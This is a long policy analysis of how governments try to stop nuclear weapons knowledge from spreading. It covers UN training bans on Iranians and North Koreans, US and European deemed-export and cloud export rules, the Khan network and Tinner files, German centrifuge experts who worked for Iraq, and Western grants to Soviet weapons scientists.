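The UN Security Council has asked governments to restrict what they teach the citizens of two countries. In Resolution 1737, adopted in December 2006, it called on all states to prevent "specialized teaching or training" of Iranians in subjects that would contribute to Iran's sensitive nuclear activities or to missiles for nuclear weapons. It did not list the subjects, and it used "calls upon", which is weaker than "decides", the word it normally uses to impose a binding obligation.

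The Council was firmer with North Korea. It made a similar call in 2009, but in Resolution 2270, of March 2016, it decided that states "shall prevent" such training and named subjects including nuclear engineering, advanced physics and advanced computer simulation. That November, in Resolution 2321, it added advanced materials science and several branches of engineering. A university can apply a list of subjects more easily than a general description. Although the North Korean ban is broader, it affects fewer people, because far more Iranians than North Koreans study abroad.

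The limits on Iranians lapsed in January 2016 under the nuclear agreement with Iran. They returned on 28 September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany used the agreement's procedure for restoring UN sanctions. Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions are back in force, so Iranian students may find courses there that other countries would refuse them. Their return probably changes little in Britain, because ATAS applied to Iranians throughout. Governments without such a scheme again have to decide which courses the resolution covers and how to keep Iranians out of them.

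### The Dutch ban on Iranian students

In 2008 the Netherlands, which had already lost centrifuge designs to a foreign employee, barred Iranian nationals from certain nuclear sites and from some specialised master's courses. The ban included Dutch citizens who also had Iranian nationality, which Iran makes difficult to give up.

A group of those affected sued the state for discrimination. A court in The Hague ruled in their favour in 2010, and the appeal court agreed in 2011. On 14 December 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court rejected the state's final appeal. The government had relied on Resolution 1737, but the resolution let each state choose how to prevent the training. The government therefore still had to justify treating Iranians differently from everyone else, and the court held that it had not.

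The return of UN sanctions does not revive the Dutch ban, because Resolution 1737 was already in force when the Supreme Court ruled. But the judgment did not prohibit all screening. A government would have a better case if it examined people individually, or could show why a particular restriction had to depend on nationality.

Dutch policy has since moved in that direction under the name "knowledge security". In January 2022 the government opened a desk to advise universities on risky partnerships and appointments. In 2025 it published a draft law under which the state would screen people seeking access to the most sensitive knowledge, whatever their nationality. This would avoid the legal fault of the 2008 ban, but officials would have to examine many more people, most of them harmless. Without such a law, universities must make most of these judgments themselves, usually with less information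 than the security services have.

### What the American reviews found

*Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004), by the Commerce Department's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General, examined how BIS ran the American rule. It counted about 846 applications for deemed exports in fiscal 2003, 7 per cent of all the licence applications BIS handled. BIS attached conditions to licences, such as keeping a foreign employee away from defence contracts, but never visited the holders to check that they complied.

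The inspector general also found that BIS had approved 78 of 107 applications for Iranians and Iraqis in four years, despite a general policy of refusing exports to their countries. BIS relied on a 1997 legal opinion that the bans on exports to Iran and Iraq did not apply to Iranian and Iraqi citizens. This distinction is reasonable for someone who has settled in America, but it contradicts the rule's premise that telling a person something amounts to sending it to their country.

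A visit to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory, showed how easily an employer could overlook the rule. One of its divisions had about 45 foreign guest researchers and a five-axis machine tool, a type that can help make centrifuges. Nobody could say which of the researchers had access to the machine or its manual. Officials believed the exemption for fundamental research covered their work and did not know that instructions for using the equipment might still need a licence.

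Whether a licence was needed depended partly on the word "and" in the Commerce definition of "use", which has the same wording as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use guidelines. Some BIS officials read the definition literally, so that only information covering all six listed activities needed a licence. The inspector general wanted to change "and" to "or", which would have required many more licences in university laboratories. The universities objected in COGR's *Summary of University Concerns with Commerce IG Report* (2004). FreightWaves' *Committee begins tackling U.S. deemed export policy* reports that BIS proposed tougher rules in 2005, withdrew them the next year after protests from industry and universities, and set up an advisory committee instead.

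The Deemed Export Advisory Committee's *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007) found that BIS received only about 900 applications a year, and that three companies had recently submitted 54 per cent of them. BIS approved about 85 per cent and returned most of the rest without a decision, often because no licence was necessary. In the previous five years it had rejected 4, 9, 6, 4 and 1 applications. Prosecutors had taken only one violation to trial. The committee noted that under the "and" reading two colleagues could each learn three of the six activities, and so have all six between them, without a licence. It still advised keeping the "and" reading unless the government replaced the whole system, because researchers understood it and depended on it.

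GAO's *Export Controls* (2011) found many of the same problems. BIS had started a programme to monitor licence conditions in fiscal 2006 and dropped it after 2007, citing its budget and other priorities. It had kept the word "and" in the definition and tried to clarify what the definition meant, but its own staff were still unsure. They told the National Institutes of Health to apply for 37 licences, spent 17 months processing the applications and then said that the agency no longer needed to apply.

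GAO found that from fiscal 2004 to 2009 the United States approved about 1.05 million skilled-work visas in high-technology fields for citizens of 13 "countries of concern", but licensed the release of technology to about 3,200 people from those countries. Many of the visa holders had jobs that involved no controlled technology, and GAO acknowledged that not all of them needed a licence. It recommended that the Commerce Department find out how many did, and the department agreed. Without that number, the figures cannot show whether employers were ignoring the rule or rarely needed a licence.

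### Discrimination, lost talent and enforcement

The Dutch plaintiffs' objection applies to the American rule too, since it also sorts people by nationality. The inspector general would also have counted country of birth. The advisory committee objected that this would treat someone who left Iran as a baby the same as someone who grew up there and had only recently become British. It proposed judging people's probable loyalty by where they had lived and what they had done. That would be fairer to many applicants, but officials may not have the information they need, and "loyalty" is a vague standard for refusing someone a job.

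BIS already allows something similar abroad. Under certain conditions, a foreign company that has received American technology can share it with employees from third countries after checking their "substantive contacts" with countries under an American arms embargo, such as regular travel, a home or a salary there. BIS states that nationality alone does not bar an employee, but it presumes a risk if the employee has such contacts. An employer can check travel and income more easily than loyalty, though people with elderly parents in Iran would probably fail the test for innocent reasons.

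Employers and universities worry more about losing good people. The advisory committee noted that non-citizens were receiving two-thirds of American engineering doctorates, and warned that companies could move their laboratories abroad to avoid the rules. On the other side, GAO's *Export Controls*, an earlier report on universities, cites an intelligence assessment that foreign access to sensitive technology had imposed a "significant but unquantifiable cost" on the United States. Neither side can quantify the harm. BIS rejected so few applications that the rule can have excluded few people directly. But delay and paperwork may have discouraged employers from hiring foreigners, and that effect would not appear in the licensing figures.

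The committee wanted to control far fewer technologies, with "high walls" around the few of real military importance and simpler treatment for companies and universities that qualified as trusted. Twelve business groups, including the National Foreign Trade Council, thought the recommendations impractical and potentially harmful to American technology (NFTC (2008)). A narrower list would still suit nuclear technology better than most fields. The committee argued that foreigners could get most American knowledge elsewhere, but this is less true of modern enrichment technology, which the supplier governments have agreed to withhold.

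Enforcement is the most serious difficulty, because the government cannot listen to every conversation in a laboratory. The rule also does not cover American citizens, who need no licence to learn anything unclassified, yet the committee observed that they were involved in most of the export violations it knew of. GAO found, however, that in six years the Commerce Department fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million for releasing technology to foreigners without permission. The largest single fine was $560,000.

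The department had meanwhile almost stopped searching visa applications for possible violations. It screened about 54,000 in fiscal 2001 and 150 in fiscal 2009. Officials said that following specific leads produced better investigations, but they gave GAO no evidence of this. The earlier method had not been very productive, since the 2001 screening yielded about 160 cases for field offices to look into, or one per 340 applications. The 2009 screening yielded one case.

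Whether an employer knows and follows the rule matters more than fines and visa checks, because only the employer knows who is about to see which drawing.

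## Controlling files, e-mail and remote access

An employer can see which foreign engineers work in its laboratory, but it may not notice when someone in another country opens a drawing on its server. Governments designed export licences for paper and blueprints, which a company delivered to a known person in a known country. Nuclear companies now keep detailed digital models of their plants, often on servers rented from cloud providers. The World Nuclear Association's *Adapting export controls on nuclear technology and information transfer* (2019) explains that these servers may be in several countries and that staff can open the same file from almost anywhere. The association, which represents the industry, would therefore base licences mainly on who can read a file and what it contains, and much less on where it goes.

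### When a file becomes an export

Under the Commerce Department's rules, any transmission out of the United States is an export. Unless an exemption applies, uploading a drawing to a foreign server is therefore an export, even if nobody there reads it.

Under the European Union's 2021 regulation, "making available" technology electronically to people outside the Union is also an export. A company in Lyon can export a drawing by letting someone in Singapore open it, even if the file stays on the company's server in Lyon. Such access can need a licence even between branches of one company, as Héau and Brockmann (2024) note in *Intangible Transfers of Technology and Software*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

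Each member state interprets the regulation for itself. By 2019 the Dutch foreign ministry was advising companies that a controlled file in a private cloud becomes an export when they grant access to someone outside the country. The server's location did not matter, provided the file was encrypted throughout and the cloud provider could not read it.

Industry wants common European guidance on electronic transfers. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU first asked for guidance in October 2021 and has since repeated the request in *Export controls in the context of cloud computing*. *Proposed guidelines on export controls for intangible technology transfers* (2025), from the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, would treat a transfer as an export only once a recipient outside the EU has opened the file in readable form.

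The Dutch test is easier to apply in advance, because a company knows who it has given access to and can show officials the list. Under DIGITALEUROPE's test, companies would not need a licence for access that nobody uses, but they would need reliable logs to know whether they had exported anything.

DIGITALEUROPE also wants no licence requirement when a foreign customer runs a program on a European server without receiving the program. That would exempt this use of the software, but the results might still be controlled technology if they helped the customer design a listed item.

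### Who the exporter is

A cloud provider moves and copies its customers' files, often without knowing what they contain. Under the European regulation, the exporter is whoever decides to transmit the technology or make it available. DIGITALEUROPE wants guidelines to state that this is the customer who controls the passwords and decryption keys, not the provider. It also wants exporters to deal with the authorities where they are based, wherever the server is.

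This puts the duty on the customer, who alone knows which of its files are controlled. But providers employ administrators, sometimes abroad, who may be able to read the data they maintain. The Dutch advice was to name these administrators on the licence application if they could read the data. DIGITALEUROPE would require a licence only if an administrator opened or downloaded the controlled material.

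BIS's password rule covers sharing a password as well as using one, if the person sharing it knows that this will release controlled technology without the required licence.

### What encryption changes

Since 2016 the Commerce rules have exempted some encrypted files. Sending or storing technology abroad is not an export if it meets four conditions:

- it is unclassified;
- it is encrypted end to end, so that it stays unreadable between sender and recipient and no third party has the means to decrypt it;
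- the encryption meets an American federal standard or is at least as effective;
- nobody has intentionally stored it in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China or Russia.

The second condition excludes any service whose provider holds the keys. A file that merely passes through an embargoed country on the internet does not count as stored there.

The exemption is less useful to the nuclear industry than it looks, because it covers drawings of machine tools, for example, but not reactor or enrichment technology. In 2019 the World Nuclear Association found that Part 810 did not mention cloud computing. The sender simply had to make sure that only an authorised recipient got the information.

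The European regulation contains no equivalent exemption, so the Dutch gave their own advice and DIGITALEUROPE asked for a common rule close to the American one. Canada's Export and Import Permits Act applies to anyone who disposes of controlled technology, or discloses its content, from a place in Canada to a place outside it. A Canadian company could argue that sending an unreadable file does not disclose its content, but the Act does not expressly exempt encrypted data.

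### A drawing opened on a business trip

Suppose an American company makes flow-forming machines, which are on the dual-use list. The company keeps an unpublished, end-to-end encrypted drawing of one on a server in Ireland. One of its engineers, an American citizen, opens the drawing on her laptop in a hotel in Brazil.

Under the Commerce rules, the engineer probably needs no licence. Storing the file in Ireland meets the four conditions, and so does sending it to Brazil, because the sender and the recipient can be the same person. She also does not release the file to a foreigner by opening it herself. If she shows the drawing to a Brazilian customer, she releases it and may need a licence. If she is an Indian citizen on a work visa, the company needs at least the permission required to show her the drawing in the United States.

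A Dutch company in the same position would have had to do more under the 2019 advice. Its engineer is outside the country, so giving her access is an export and the application must name her, although a general European authorisation often covers such cases. Under DIGITALEUROPE's proposal, she would still export the drawing by opening it. The World Nuclear Association would treat only access by a third party from another country as an export, and would let employees open files while travelling if their company controlled access properly. The Association's approach seems the most sensible of the three for her case, because she already knows the design and takes that knowledge to Brazil even if she leaves the laptop behind.

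If the drawing shows a reactor coolant pump instead, Part 810 applies and the American company cannot rely on the encryption exemption. A cautious company would ask the Department of Energy before the trip.

### How authorities find violations

Customs officers cannot stop a download at the border. Héau and Brockmann write that governments usually depend on their intelligence services to learn of transfers of unlisted technology covered by a catch-all control. Otherwise, they rely largely on companies' records, visits, audits and people who report what they have seen.

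An access log is useful only if a company has marked its controlled files and decided which employees may open them. An auditor can then compare the log with the company's licences. The World Nuclear Association argues that cloud services make this easier because companies can track every transmission. That is true of files, but a log does not record what an engineer explains on a video call. End-to-end encryption also prevents the cloud provider from telling investigators what a file contained, so the company under investigation may hold the best evidence.

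The case of 3D Systems, an American company that makes 3D printers and prints parts to order, began with a tip and a visit. According to the American authorities, the company's staff e-mailed controlled aerospace designs to a subsidiary in China between 2012 and 2019, often to get a price quote. The company's system automatically backed up the e-mails to a server in Germany. Two foreign employees in the United States also had access to controlled data. The company had no formal compliance system, labelled controlled files poorly and did not keep proper records of the transfers.

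Investigators first learned of possible problems when a customer of the subsidiary made a voluntary disclosure and a federal agent visited the company to explain the rules. The authorities alleged 151 violations of the arms and dual-use rules. In 2023 the company agreed to penalties of up to $27 million, outside audits and a better compliance system. The case documents show no intention to help a missile programme. Proper encryption could have brought some of the German back-ups under the later exemption, but not the e-mails to China, because the subsidiary had to open the files to price the work.

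The violations went on for years before anyone noticed, even though the company had contracts with the Defense Department and NASA. A firm that had no government customers, or that tried to avoid detection, would probably be harder to catch.

The World Nuclear Association proposes giving companies with good information security a general licence, subject to audit. This would reward good security, but officials would examine fewer transfers beforehand, as is already the case under Part 810's general authorization.

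### Violations in the missile trade

Nobody has published a comparable survey of nuclear cases. Héau and Brockmann's study concerns the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of 35 supplier states that defines technology in almost the same words as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They sort possible violations by how the technology passes and which weakness lets it happen. In shortened form:

| How the technology passes | Typical weakness |
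|---|---|
| Shared servers and file exchange | Poor control over who can open files; no encryption |
| Files sent to customers or suppliers abroad | No compliance system along the supply chain; wrong classification |
| Sale of data or software | Too little checking of the real user; false licence applications |
| A foreign investor gains control of a company | No government screening of investments; poor control over access |
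| Foreign employees and visiting researchers | Weak screening; confusion about the research exemptions |
| Help given abroad, by video or as paid consulting | Ignorance of the rules; too little checking of the customer |

3D Systems is mainly an example of the first two, and Jonathan Yet Wing Soong's sale of software to a Beijing university is an example of the third. His employer, a non-profit research corporation, relied on him to screen its customers. He knew that the university was on an American restricted list, and he also arranged for the university to receive the passcodes. In 2023, a court sentenced him to 20 months in prison. Public documents do not explain how investigators found out.

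A Norwegian case shows how hard it is to classify joint research. In January 2015 Norway expelled a professor at the University of Agder over work with Chinese researchers on very fast aircraft. A district court overturned the expulsion that September because it accepted that the work was basic science. An appeal court disagreed. It held that the work had a specific military application and that the collaboration itself, rather than the published articles, had transferred the knowledge.

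The typology is a good checklist for a company, but it cannot show which violations are most common because it draws on 22 cases and risks from only four exporting states. Most prosecuted cases with public records are American, partly because the United States controls more kinds of transfer and publicises its prosecutions.

### The Khan network's digital drawings

The best-known nuclear files came from the network that A. Q. Khan built after leaving Amsterdam. When the IAEA ended its special investigation of Libya in September 2008, it warned that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, "enabling easier use and dissemination" (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2008). The information covered centrifuges and, "more disturbing" to the agency, the design of nuclear weapons.

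Libya received weapon documents from the network in late 2001 or early 2002 and handed them over in 2003. They went into storage abroad under IAEA seal. The agency found no sign that Libya had worked on a weapon, and concluded that Libya could not have designed or made the components. But interviews and computer files showed that members of the network had much more weapons information, some of it more recent than a related document found in Iran.

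Some of the files belonged to the Swiss engineer Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco. Swiss authorities accused them of helping to run a workshop in Malaysia that made centrifuge parts for Libya. In 2004 investigators seized their papers and more than 1,000 megabytes of encrypted files, about as much as two compact discs can hold. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) reported that the files included designs for weapons smaller and more sophisticated than the one in the Libyan documents, a Chinese warhead tested in 1966. A smaller design would be more useful to a country that wanted to put a warhead on a missile.

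Official Swiss reports confirm that the Tinners had plans for nuclear weapons. It is less certain that the plans were advanced and came from Pakistan, because that claim depends largely on Albright and his unnamed sources. HeraldNet's *Smugglers had design for advanced warhead, report says* reports that Pakistan denied any foreigner had access to its designs, and that IAEA officials would neither confirm nor deny that a second design existed. An IAEA official quoted by The Independent said a bomb design the network had sent electronically was "not a complete design" but would still be very useful.

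### Why nobody can count the copies

On 14 November 2007 the Swiss government ordered the destruction of everything seized from the Tinners, including evidence unrelated to weapon design. It said it wanted to keep the weapon plans out of the wrong hands. A diplomat quoted in Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* said that a country that could protect so many bank accounts "can guard a few CDs", and suspected that the real purpose was to hide the family's work for Western intelligence.

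In *Fall Tinner* (2009), the Swiss parliament's oversight delegation (Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation der Eidgenössischen Räte) judged the order disproportionate. It found no specific threat to the plans at the time and thought the government could have guarded them better. The United States had suggested giving the plans to a nuclear-weapon state, which would have let Swiss prosecutors keep using them, but the government never considered this.

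The destruction was also incomplete. In December 2008 a prosecutor found 39 binders of copies in his office's archive. The Commissions de gestion des Chambres fédérales' *Rapport annuel 2009* (2010) explains that the police had copied the file in 2006 and offered the prosecutors a spare set. Someone in the office accepted it without telling the prosecutor in charge, and everyone forgot about it. Copies held by two federal courts had also survived.

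This time the government kept the evidence until the trial was over, but gave prosecutors a version with filler text in place of the weapons passages. It announced the destruction of the copies on 26 March 2013, according to the chronology in the Swiss Parliament's *Fall Tinner*. The copies included 58 pages on making nuclear weapons, Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* reported. IAEA staff supervised the destruction and took away a few documents on enrichment.

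If the Swiss state could lose track of paper copies in its own archives, nobody could expect to trace every digital copy in a smuggling network. Inspectors could also tell from older media that material might be missing, but a copied computer file need not leave such a clue. In the 1980s Libya obtained plans for nuclear plants on microfiche, in two boxes whose numbers were not consecutive, so the IAEA could at least suspect that there were other boxes.

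In 2008 the Tinners were refusing to tell the Swiss where the designs were, and Pakistan would not let the IAEA question Khan, who might also have known. The weapon design had reportedly also turned up on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. A senior IAEA official told Albright that others must have received the designs, and asked how the authorities could recover them without knowing who had them.

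## Keeping weapons specialists from selling their skills

A weapons programme with stolen drawings still needs people who can build from them, and some programmes have hired such people abroad. A government can threaten its specialists with prosecution or try to give them better work at home. West Germany relied on the law in the 1980s, and several of its centrifuge experts sold their services to Iraq. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that many more specialists would do the same, and began paying Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research.

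### The German centrifuge experts in Iraq

Iraq started its centrifuge programme in 1987 with the old American design by Jesse Beams, and soon had trouble making the parts. The fullest account of what happened next is *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, a 2003 study on exportcontrols.info by Albright's Institute for Science and International Security. It draws on trial records and interviews with the Germans and Iraqis involved, who sometimes contradicted one another.

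The Iraqis found their experts through H+H Metalform, a German company that made flow-forming machines and was half owned by an Iraqi trading company. In spring 1988 H+H's co-owner, Dietrich Hinze, took Walter Busse to Baghdad. Busse had managed the production of steel-rotor centrifuges for Urenco at the German company MAN. He had retired, but a former colleague said he still took consulting work because his son was in danger of losing his house. The Iraqis showed him about 120 drawings, and he and Hinze told them which machines they needed and who sold them. Busse also recommended a former colleague, the physical chemist Bruno Stemmler.

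Stemmler still worked at MAN but resented the company. He had lost his post as head of its separation laboratory in 1972 and thought MAN had paid him too little for his discoveries. In August 1988 he flew to Baghdad with a stack of documents 20 to 30 centimetres thick. The stack included drawings marked G1 and G2, apparently the German machines whose documents Khan had translated at Almelo. When Hinze asked whether this was dangerous, Stemmler replied that the documents were his own know-how and he could do what he liked with them.

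The Iraqis later said the drawings were Stemmler's most important contribution, but they also questioned him for hours. They often saw him alone, because they thought he would say less in front of colleagues. He repaired a vacuum fault that had been holding up their tests and explained how to coat rotors against corrosion. He expected to spend months in Iraq on the coating, which he said "takes a long time to develop a feeling for". Some of his answers were wrong or incomplete, but one Iraqi expert said even these had helped the team think through its problems. Stemmler received at least 150,000 marks and hoped for much more, including a professorship in Baghdad and a house on the Tigris.

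In 1989 Stemmler brought in his friend Karl Heinz Schaab, a former MAN technician whose small company made carbon-fibre parts. Schaab had left MAN in 1982, bitter that his superiors had kept his name off valuable patents. In exportcontrols.info's *Personal Reflections on Cooperation with Iraq in the 1980s*, he wrote that the work would have brought his employees better pay and tasks that suited their training. His company supplied 38 carbon-fibre rotors and testing equipment, and its records show income of about a million marks from Iraq.

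That autumn Schaab met the Iraqis in a Vienna hotel and sold them drawings of an advanced Urenco centrifuge for 100,000 marks. Stemmler had provided the drawings and left them in a railway station locker. He had asked Schaab to sell them because he had already given the Iraqis so many documents that he doubted they would pay him a good price.

In April 1990, Schaab also spent three evenings in an Iraqi laboratory, where he assembled a rotor and helped test it. The rotor reached only half the intended speed because the vacuum was poor, and an abrupt stop then damaged it. He thought the Iraqi scientists knew what they wanted but lacked people who could translate a design into steps on a machine. Schaab could do that and also run the machine.

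By the time allied bombing began in January 1991, Iraq had run single centrifuges for many months but had not enriched a significant amount of uranium. Inspectors believed the team was close to being able to build and operate a centrifuge with confidence. exportcontrols.info estimates that, if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, by the mid-1990s it would probably have had plants making enough uranium for several bombs a year. That timetable seems optimistic, because Iraq had planned a factory for 1,000 centrifuges a year before it had a working prototype, construction was well behind schedule, and the steel rotors had caused persistent trouble. Still, in about two years the Germans had moved the programme from an inefficient old design to a modern one that was close to working.

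### How Germany dealt with them

Colleagues at MAN knew what was happening by September 1988, when Stemmler asked one of them for centrifuge parts and said openly that Iraq or Iran was interested. The colleague refused, tried to talk him out of it and suggested that they both forget the meeting. Someone eventually alerted the authorities, and in July 1989 the police questioned Stemmler, Busse and Hinze for a day. Hinze recalled that they mainly wanted to know whether the men had applied properly for export licences. The police released all three without charge. Schaab made the Vienna sale and nearly all his deliveries after this, and exportcontrols.info suggests that the inquiry may even have made the group feel safe.

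In December 1991 Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, confirmed that Western experts had helped Iraq but did not name them (Los Angeles Times, 1991). A German court convicted Schaab in 1993 of exporting rotors illegally, which it treated as a minor offence. The rest came out after August 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected and Iraq decided to reveal much more about its programme. Schaab fled in 1996 to Brazil, where he spent 15 months in jail before the supreme court ruled in his favour. He then went home voluntarily and pleaded guilty to treason for selling the Vienna drawings.

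The court sentenced him to five years but freed him because of the time he had already served. It counted each month in the Brazilian jail as three because conditions there were so harsh. With about three months in a German prison, that came to four years, and German prisoners normally serve only two-thirds of a sentence. He also paid 80,000 marks in fines and fees, less than Iraq had paid for the drawings.

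The prosecutors had a difficult case because the treason law was written with ideological spies in mind, and Schaab had acted for money. Nearly all the drawings also bore the lowest secrecy marking or none, so the prosecutors had to argue that the drawings were more sensitive together than individually. His lawyer, who also represented Hinze, later conceded in remarks published by the Institute for Science and International Security that some of what the two had delivered was "highly classified". A court had convicted H+H's managers in 1994 over arms and missile exports, but prosecutors never charged them over centrifuges. Stemmler and Busse died before Iraq's disclosures and never faced charges.

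None of the three experts was destitute. Stemmler had a salary, Busse was retired and Schaab owned a business. But all three wanted money, and two felt MAN had cheated them of credit. An employer might have noticed that resentment sooner than customs officers or police could.

### The foreign expert in Iran

In November 2011 the IAEA (2011) reported "strong indications" that a foreign expert's work had helped Iran develop a system for setting off the explosives around a bomb's core evenly, and instruments to record the result. A member state had told the agency that he had spent much of his career on this technology in his own country's weapons programme. He was in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002, officially to help it make nanodiamonds, tiny industrial diamonds that form in explosions. He also lectured there on the physics of explosions.

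The agency did not name him, but press reports and *Iran's Work and Foreign Assistance on a Multipoint Initiation System* (Albright, Brannan and colleagues, 2011) identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked for about thirty years at Chelyabinsk-70, a Soviet nuclear weapons laboratory. According to Albright and his colleagues, he had money troubles when he approached the Iranian embassy in 1995.

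Danilenko denied any weapons work. He told the broadcaster RFE/RL that he understood "absolutely nothing in nuclear physics" and had only lectured on making diamonds with explosives. He argued that he could not have left Iran so easily if he had known its secrets. The director of a company where he had worked said that nanodiamonds had nothing to do with weapons, according to Al Arabiya's *Soviet scientist denies helping Iran to develop atomic bomb*. Danilenko had helped to discover how to make nanodiamonds in the 1960s, so he had certainly not invented the subject as a cover.

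The case against Danilenko begins with the man who hired him, Seyed Abbas Shahmoradi, who headed the research centre that Albright says ran Iran's secret nuclear work. Albright finds it implausible that Shahmoradi would want him only for diamonds. He also points out that in 2003 Iran tested an instrument for measuring shock waves that Danilenko had described in a joint paper more than ten years earlier. In *Vyacheslav Danilenko*, a review of Danilenko's publications for Albright's institute, Gorwitz reports that Danilenko told the IAEA he could not exclude other uses of what he had taught. Gorwitz acknowledges that public sources do not show how much he passed on.

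A large steel chamber is also in dispute. The IAEA believed that Iran had installed it at the Parchin military site in 2000 for explosive tests, and that it matched one in Danilenko's publications. He denied any part in building it, and a former IAEA inspector rejected the agency's claim about its purpose, according to Global Issues' *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim* (2011). IAEA officials found no chamber when they entered the building in September 2015, but Iran had altered the site extensively since the agency first asked to see it in 2012. New satellite images also supported earlier signs that a large cylinder was there in 2000.

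In its final assessment, the IAEA (2015) was more cautious about Danilenko, concluding that Iran "could have benefitted" from him. Iran confirmed that he was there from 1996 to 2001 but maintained that he worked on nanodiamonds. Shahmoradi's role makes it hard to believe that Iran had no other use for him, but no public evidence proves that Danilenko knew of one. Even at the time, an export-control official would have had trouble judging the case, because nanodiamonds are a real civilian product and the physics in the lectures is much the same for civilian and weapons work.

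### Paying Soviet weapons scientists

Danilenko was the kind of person Western governments had worried about since 1991. The fear, according to the Arms Control Association, was that impoverished weapons experts would sell their skills, especially to Iran and North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began work in 1994. A similar centre followed in Kiev.

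The centres paid weapons scientists to do civilian research "so that they will not sell their knowledge" (Congressional Research Service, 2006). Scientists at a weapons institute proposed a project, their own government had to approve it, and the sponsoring governments chose which projects to fund. The centre then paid the participants directly, so their institute could not keep the wages.

The US Department of Energy started its own programme, the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, in 1994. It paid for non-military work in the short term and was supposed to create permanent jobs in private companies. By October 2007 it had 929 projects, finished or under way, at about 200 facilities in the former Soviet bloc, according to Bellona (2008), a Norwegian environmental group.

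A scientist who receives a grant has less need for money but can still sell secrets. A National Academies Press study warned that the Moscow centre could not stop determined espionage by itself, and that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs could do serious damage.

### Would Russian scientists have gone?

The best evidence on whether the grants worked comes from a survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists by Deborah Ball of the Livermore laboratory and the sociologist Theodore Gerber. They published it in 2005 in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, and an accompanying conference paper, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, gives the main results. About 20 per cent said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, while Russian grants made no such difference.

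The 20 per cent figure does not predict how many would leave. A scientist can consider a job without taking it, and one who would consider Syria might still prefer Germany. But others may have hidden their willingness from an interviewer.

The survey also left out the scientists most important to nuclear weapons. It covered twenty institutes, but the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* reports that Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy, which ran the weapons laboratories, refused access to its institutes. The finding about grants may therefore not apply to bomb designers, who worked in closed cities under closer supervision.

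The grants were also not assigned at random. Scientists who won Western money may already have had Western colleagues and better prospects, and so less interest in working for North Korea. Russian grants did not show the same pattern, which partly answers this objection, since one would expect them to if grants simply went to the ablest scientists. But Western grants may still have gone to people who were already inclined towards the West. The survey's sponsors also had a stake in the result. The State Department funded the survey and managed American support for the science centres, and Ball's laboratory worked for the Energy Department.

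### The 2007 audit

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined who was receiving the Energy Department's money. The department said it had engaged nearly 17,000 scientists. GAO checked 97 projects with roughly 6,500 participants and found that more than half claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. It also concluded that the department had overstated how many private-sector jobs the programme had created, as Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008) and Bellona reported.

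Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian weapons institutes told the auditors that the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. Congressman John Dingell asked whether the programme had "perversely funded" a new generation of weapons scientists.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which ran the programme for the Energy Department, agreed that it should document scientists' weapons backgrounds more rigorously and measure new jobs better. It disagreed with GAO's overall conclusion and with the recommendation to reassess whether the programme was still needed.

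The figure for participants without weapons experience is less damning than it sounds, because a research project needs technicians as well as designers, and Iraq's experience suggests that a foreign programme may lack good technicians. But the department had not chosen these people because a foreign programme might want them, and it could not claim to be keeping weapons experts at home if it did not know who the experts were. Recruiting young scientists is harder to defend, because they had not worked for the Soviet weapons programme and the grants may have helped bring them into institutes where they could learn weapons skills.

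### Whether the exodus happened

Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, wrote that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories. Most of those he describes had become traders or handymen in Russian cities. The grants were only part of the reason so few sold secrets, since many of these scientists found work outside science.

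By then the concern had shifted from emigration to teaching. Parrish and Robinson (2000) argued that foreigners were increasingly coming to former Soviet institutes to be trained. In July 1998 Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. The IAEA also had information that in 1997 Iranians had asked an institute in a nuclear-weapon state for courses on neutron calculations and shock waves, though Iran said there was no evidence for this. Grants that keep scientists at Russian institutes do little to prevent such teaching, so governments have to screen the students instead.

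Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the Moscow centre, which moved to Kazakhstan in 2015. As a result, Western governments lost one of their regular contacts with Russian weapons institutes and a chance to notice which specialists were trying to sell their skills elsewhere.

The small number of known cases is somewhat reassuring, but such work can stay hidden for years. When Schweitzer published his judgment in 2000, Danilenko was in Iran, and the public did not learn his name until 2011.

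## Sanctioning and killing nuclear scientists

Saeed Borji, a mechanical engineer, was one of the Iranians who learned from Danilenko. Danilenko trained him around 2000 to make detonators and use explosive chambers, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*. The United States put Borji on a sanctions list in 2019, and Israel killed him in June 2025. Licences and visa checks come too late for people who already have the knowledge. Governments that want to stop such people from using it have tried isolating them and, in some cases, killing them. Most of the recent evidence on these measures comes from Iran.

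### How a scientist gets onto a sanctions list

In December 2006, UN Security Council Resolution 1737 asked all states to limit what they taught Iranians and ordered them to freeze the assets of the people and organisations listed in its annex. Resolution 1747 added more names in March 2007, including Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western and Israeli intelligence considered the architect of Iran's weapons programme, and Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, a nuclear physicist whom the Council described as a senior defence ministry scientist. The Council at first only asked states to be watchful when listed people travelled, but in 2010 it ordered states to refuse them entry, with some exceptions.

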